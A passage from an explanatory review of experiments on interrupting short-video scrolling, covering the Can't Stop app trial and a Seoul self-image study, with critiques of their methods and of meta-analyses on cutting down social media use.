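Other researchers interrupt scrolling without limiting total use. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, installed an app on the Android phones of volunteers in the United States and the United Kingdom for a week. The app timed continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts, and stopped timing if the person switched to messaging or posting. After 15 minutes, it randomly chose one of three interruptions.

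The pop-up suggested taking a break, and people could dismiss it with a tap. The visual version gradually covered the screen with black spots. In the third version the phone vibrated, at first weakly every five seconds and then harder and more often. The spots and the vibration both took three and a half minutes to reach full strength.

| Interruption | Median time until scrolling stopped | Median time until the next long session |
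|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 3.2 hours |
| Black spots | 56 seconds | 3.3 hours |

These results cover the 104 people who encountered all three interruptions. The pop-up clearly worked better than the spots, but its advantage over the vibration could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show how much any of the interruptions shortened a session, because the app interrupted every long session. Some people would have stopped at about the same point without an interruption. About 90% of the spots appeared in the last 30 seconds of the build-up, so someone who stopped after 56 seconds had seen very few of them and may have stopped for another reason.

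The payments could also have made people stop scrolling sooner. Participants earned about 60 cents for each questionnaire they completed, and a questionnaire appeared only once they had stopped scrolling after an interruption. The pop-up was the most obvious sign that money was available.

The return times can also overstate how long people stayed away, because the app recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes. If someone came back after one minute and scrolled for 14, the app did not record it. Even among the recorded sessions, 13.7% began within five minutes of the last one. A pop-up can therefore end a session within seconds and still barely change the day's total, as happened with TikTok's own reminder.

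Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that people with poor self-control need the explicit pop-up more than others do, but their results on stopping times are mixed. The pop-up's advantage over the vibration was larger among people with low self-control, but also among people with low impulsivity. These are mostly different people, since self-control and impulsivity scores had a correlation of −0.72. It would be premature to design apps around either result.

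A week is also too short to see whether people get used to a pop-up. One 13-year-old in the British pilots described obeying a time limit for a few days and then pressing "ignore" whenever it appeared. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026), a review of such tools, found encouraging short-term results for small barriers to habitual scrolling, but little long-term follow-up.

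### A black screen every 20 clips

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, tested whether people stop scrolling when they see themselves doing it. In a Seoul laboratory furnished with cushions and blankets, 84 young adults watched their own YouTube Shorts feed for as long as they liked, up to 30 minutes. After every 20 clips, a full-screen interruption paused the feed for five seconds.

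| What filled the screen | Average number of clips watched |
|---|---|
| A selfie taken earlier | 53.6 |
| Nothing (black screen) | 56.6 |
| Live image from the front camera | 61.3 |
| The viewer's name | 94.4 |

The black screen, intended as the control, worked as well as the camera. In interviews, many people said they saw their own faces reflected in it. One recalled noticing the reflection and realising that 20 or 30 minutes had gone by. People who got the black screen were the most willing to use the app again, while some people found the selfie unpleasant.

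The theory behind the experiment is that seeing yourself makes you more self-aware, and that self-awareness makes you stop. But the four groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire on self-awareness, so the data don't support the first step. People may stop simply because the video vanishes for a few seconds. The name did worse even though it also interrupted the video, perhaps because it looked like part of the feed. One participant compared it to a YouTube advertisement.

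The study had no group that watched undisturbed, so 94 clips could be a normal number or an already reduced one. The number of clips is also a poor measure of session length. Someone who watched for the full half-hour would get through 94 clips at 19 seconds each, or 57 at 32 seconds each, so the interruptions may have made people swipe less often without making them stop sooner. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether people opened Shorts again after the session.

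### Longer trials and narrower ones

Reviews of experiments on cutting down on social media reach different conclusions. According to Dolan, a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 trials found a modest average gain in wellbeing. Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed the studies in Ferguson's meta-analysis by how long the restriction lasted and argued that cutting down helps.

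The length of a trial probably affects its results. Families in the British pilots described a first week of frustration followed by more calm, so a one-week trial would mainly measure the frustration. In Castelo and colleagues' trial, people rated their mood by text message four times a week, and the ratings kept rising through the two weeks of blocking. But some of the gain could fade once the novelty wears off, and two weeks is too short to tell.

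The type of use a trial restricts may matter even more than how long the trial lasts. A limit on "social media" covers both a TikTok feed and a Snapchat group chat, and restricting them could have opposite effects that cancel out. For example, if losing an hour of scrolling raised someone's wellbeing by 3 points and losing touch with friends lowered it by 3, a limit on both would show no effect.

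Some evidence supports such a split. Dolan reports that in the 2021 experiment that came after Hunt's, following real-life friends was associated with less loneliness and following strangers with more depression. A 2023 trial by the same group combined a one-hour cap with muting strangers on Instagram and giving up TikTok. Students compared themselves with others less, but it's unclear which change was responsible.

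*Can't Stop* and the Seoul experiment studied short-video feeds in isolation. *Can't Stop* measured how soon people stopped scrolling, and the Seoul experiment measured how many clips they watched. Both recorded people's opinions of the interruption, but neither tracked how they felt in the weeks afterwards. The trials that tracked wellbeing mostly restricted social media or the whole phone. The Douyin trial, however, kept people off a single short-video app for four weeks and tracked their mental health, and they ended up feeling worse.
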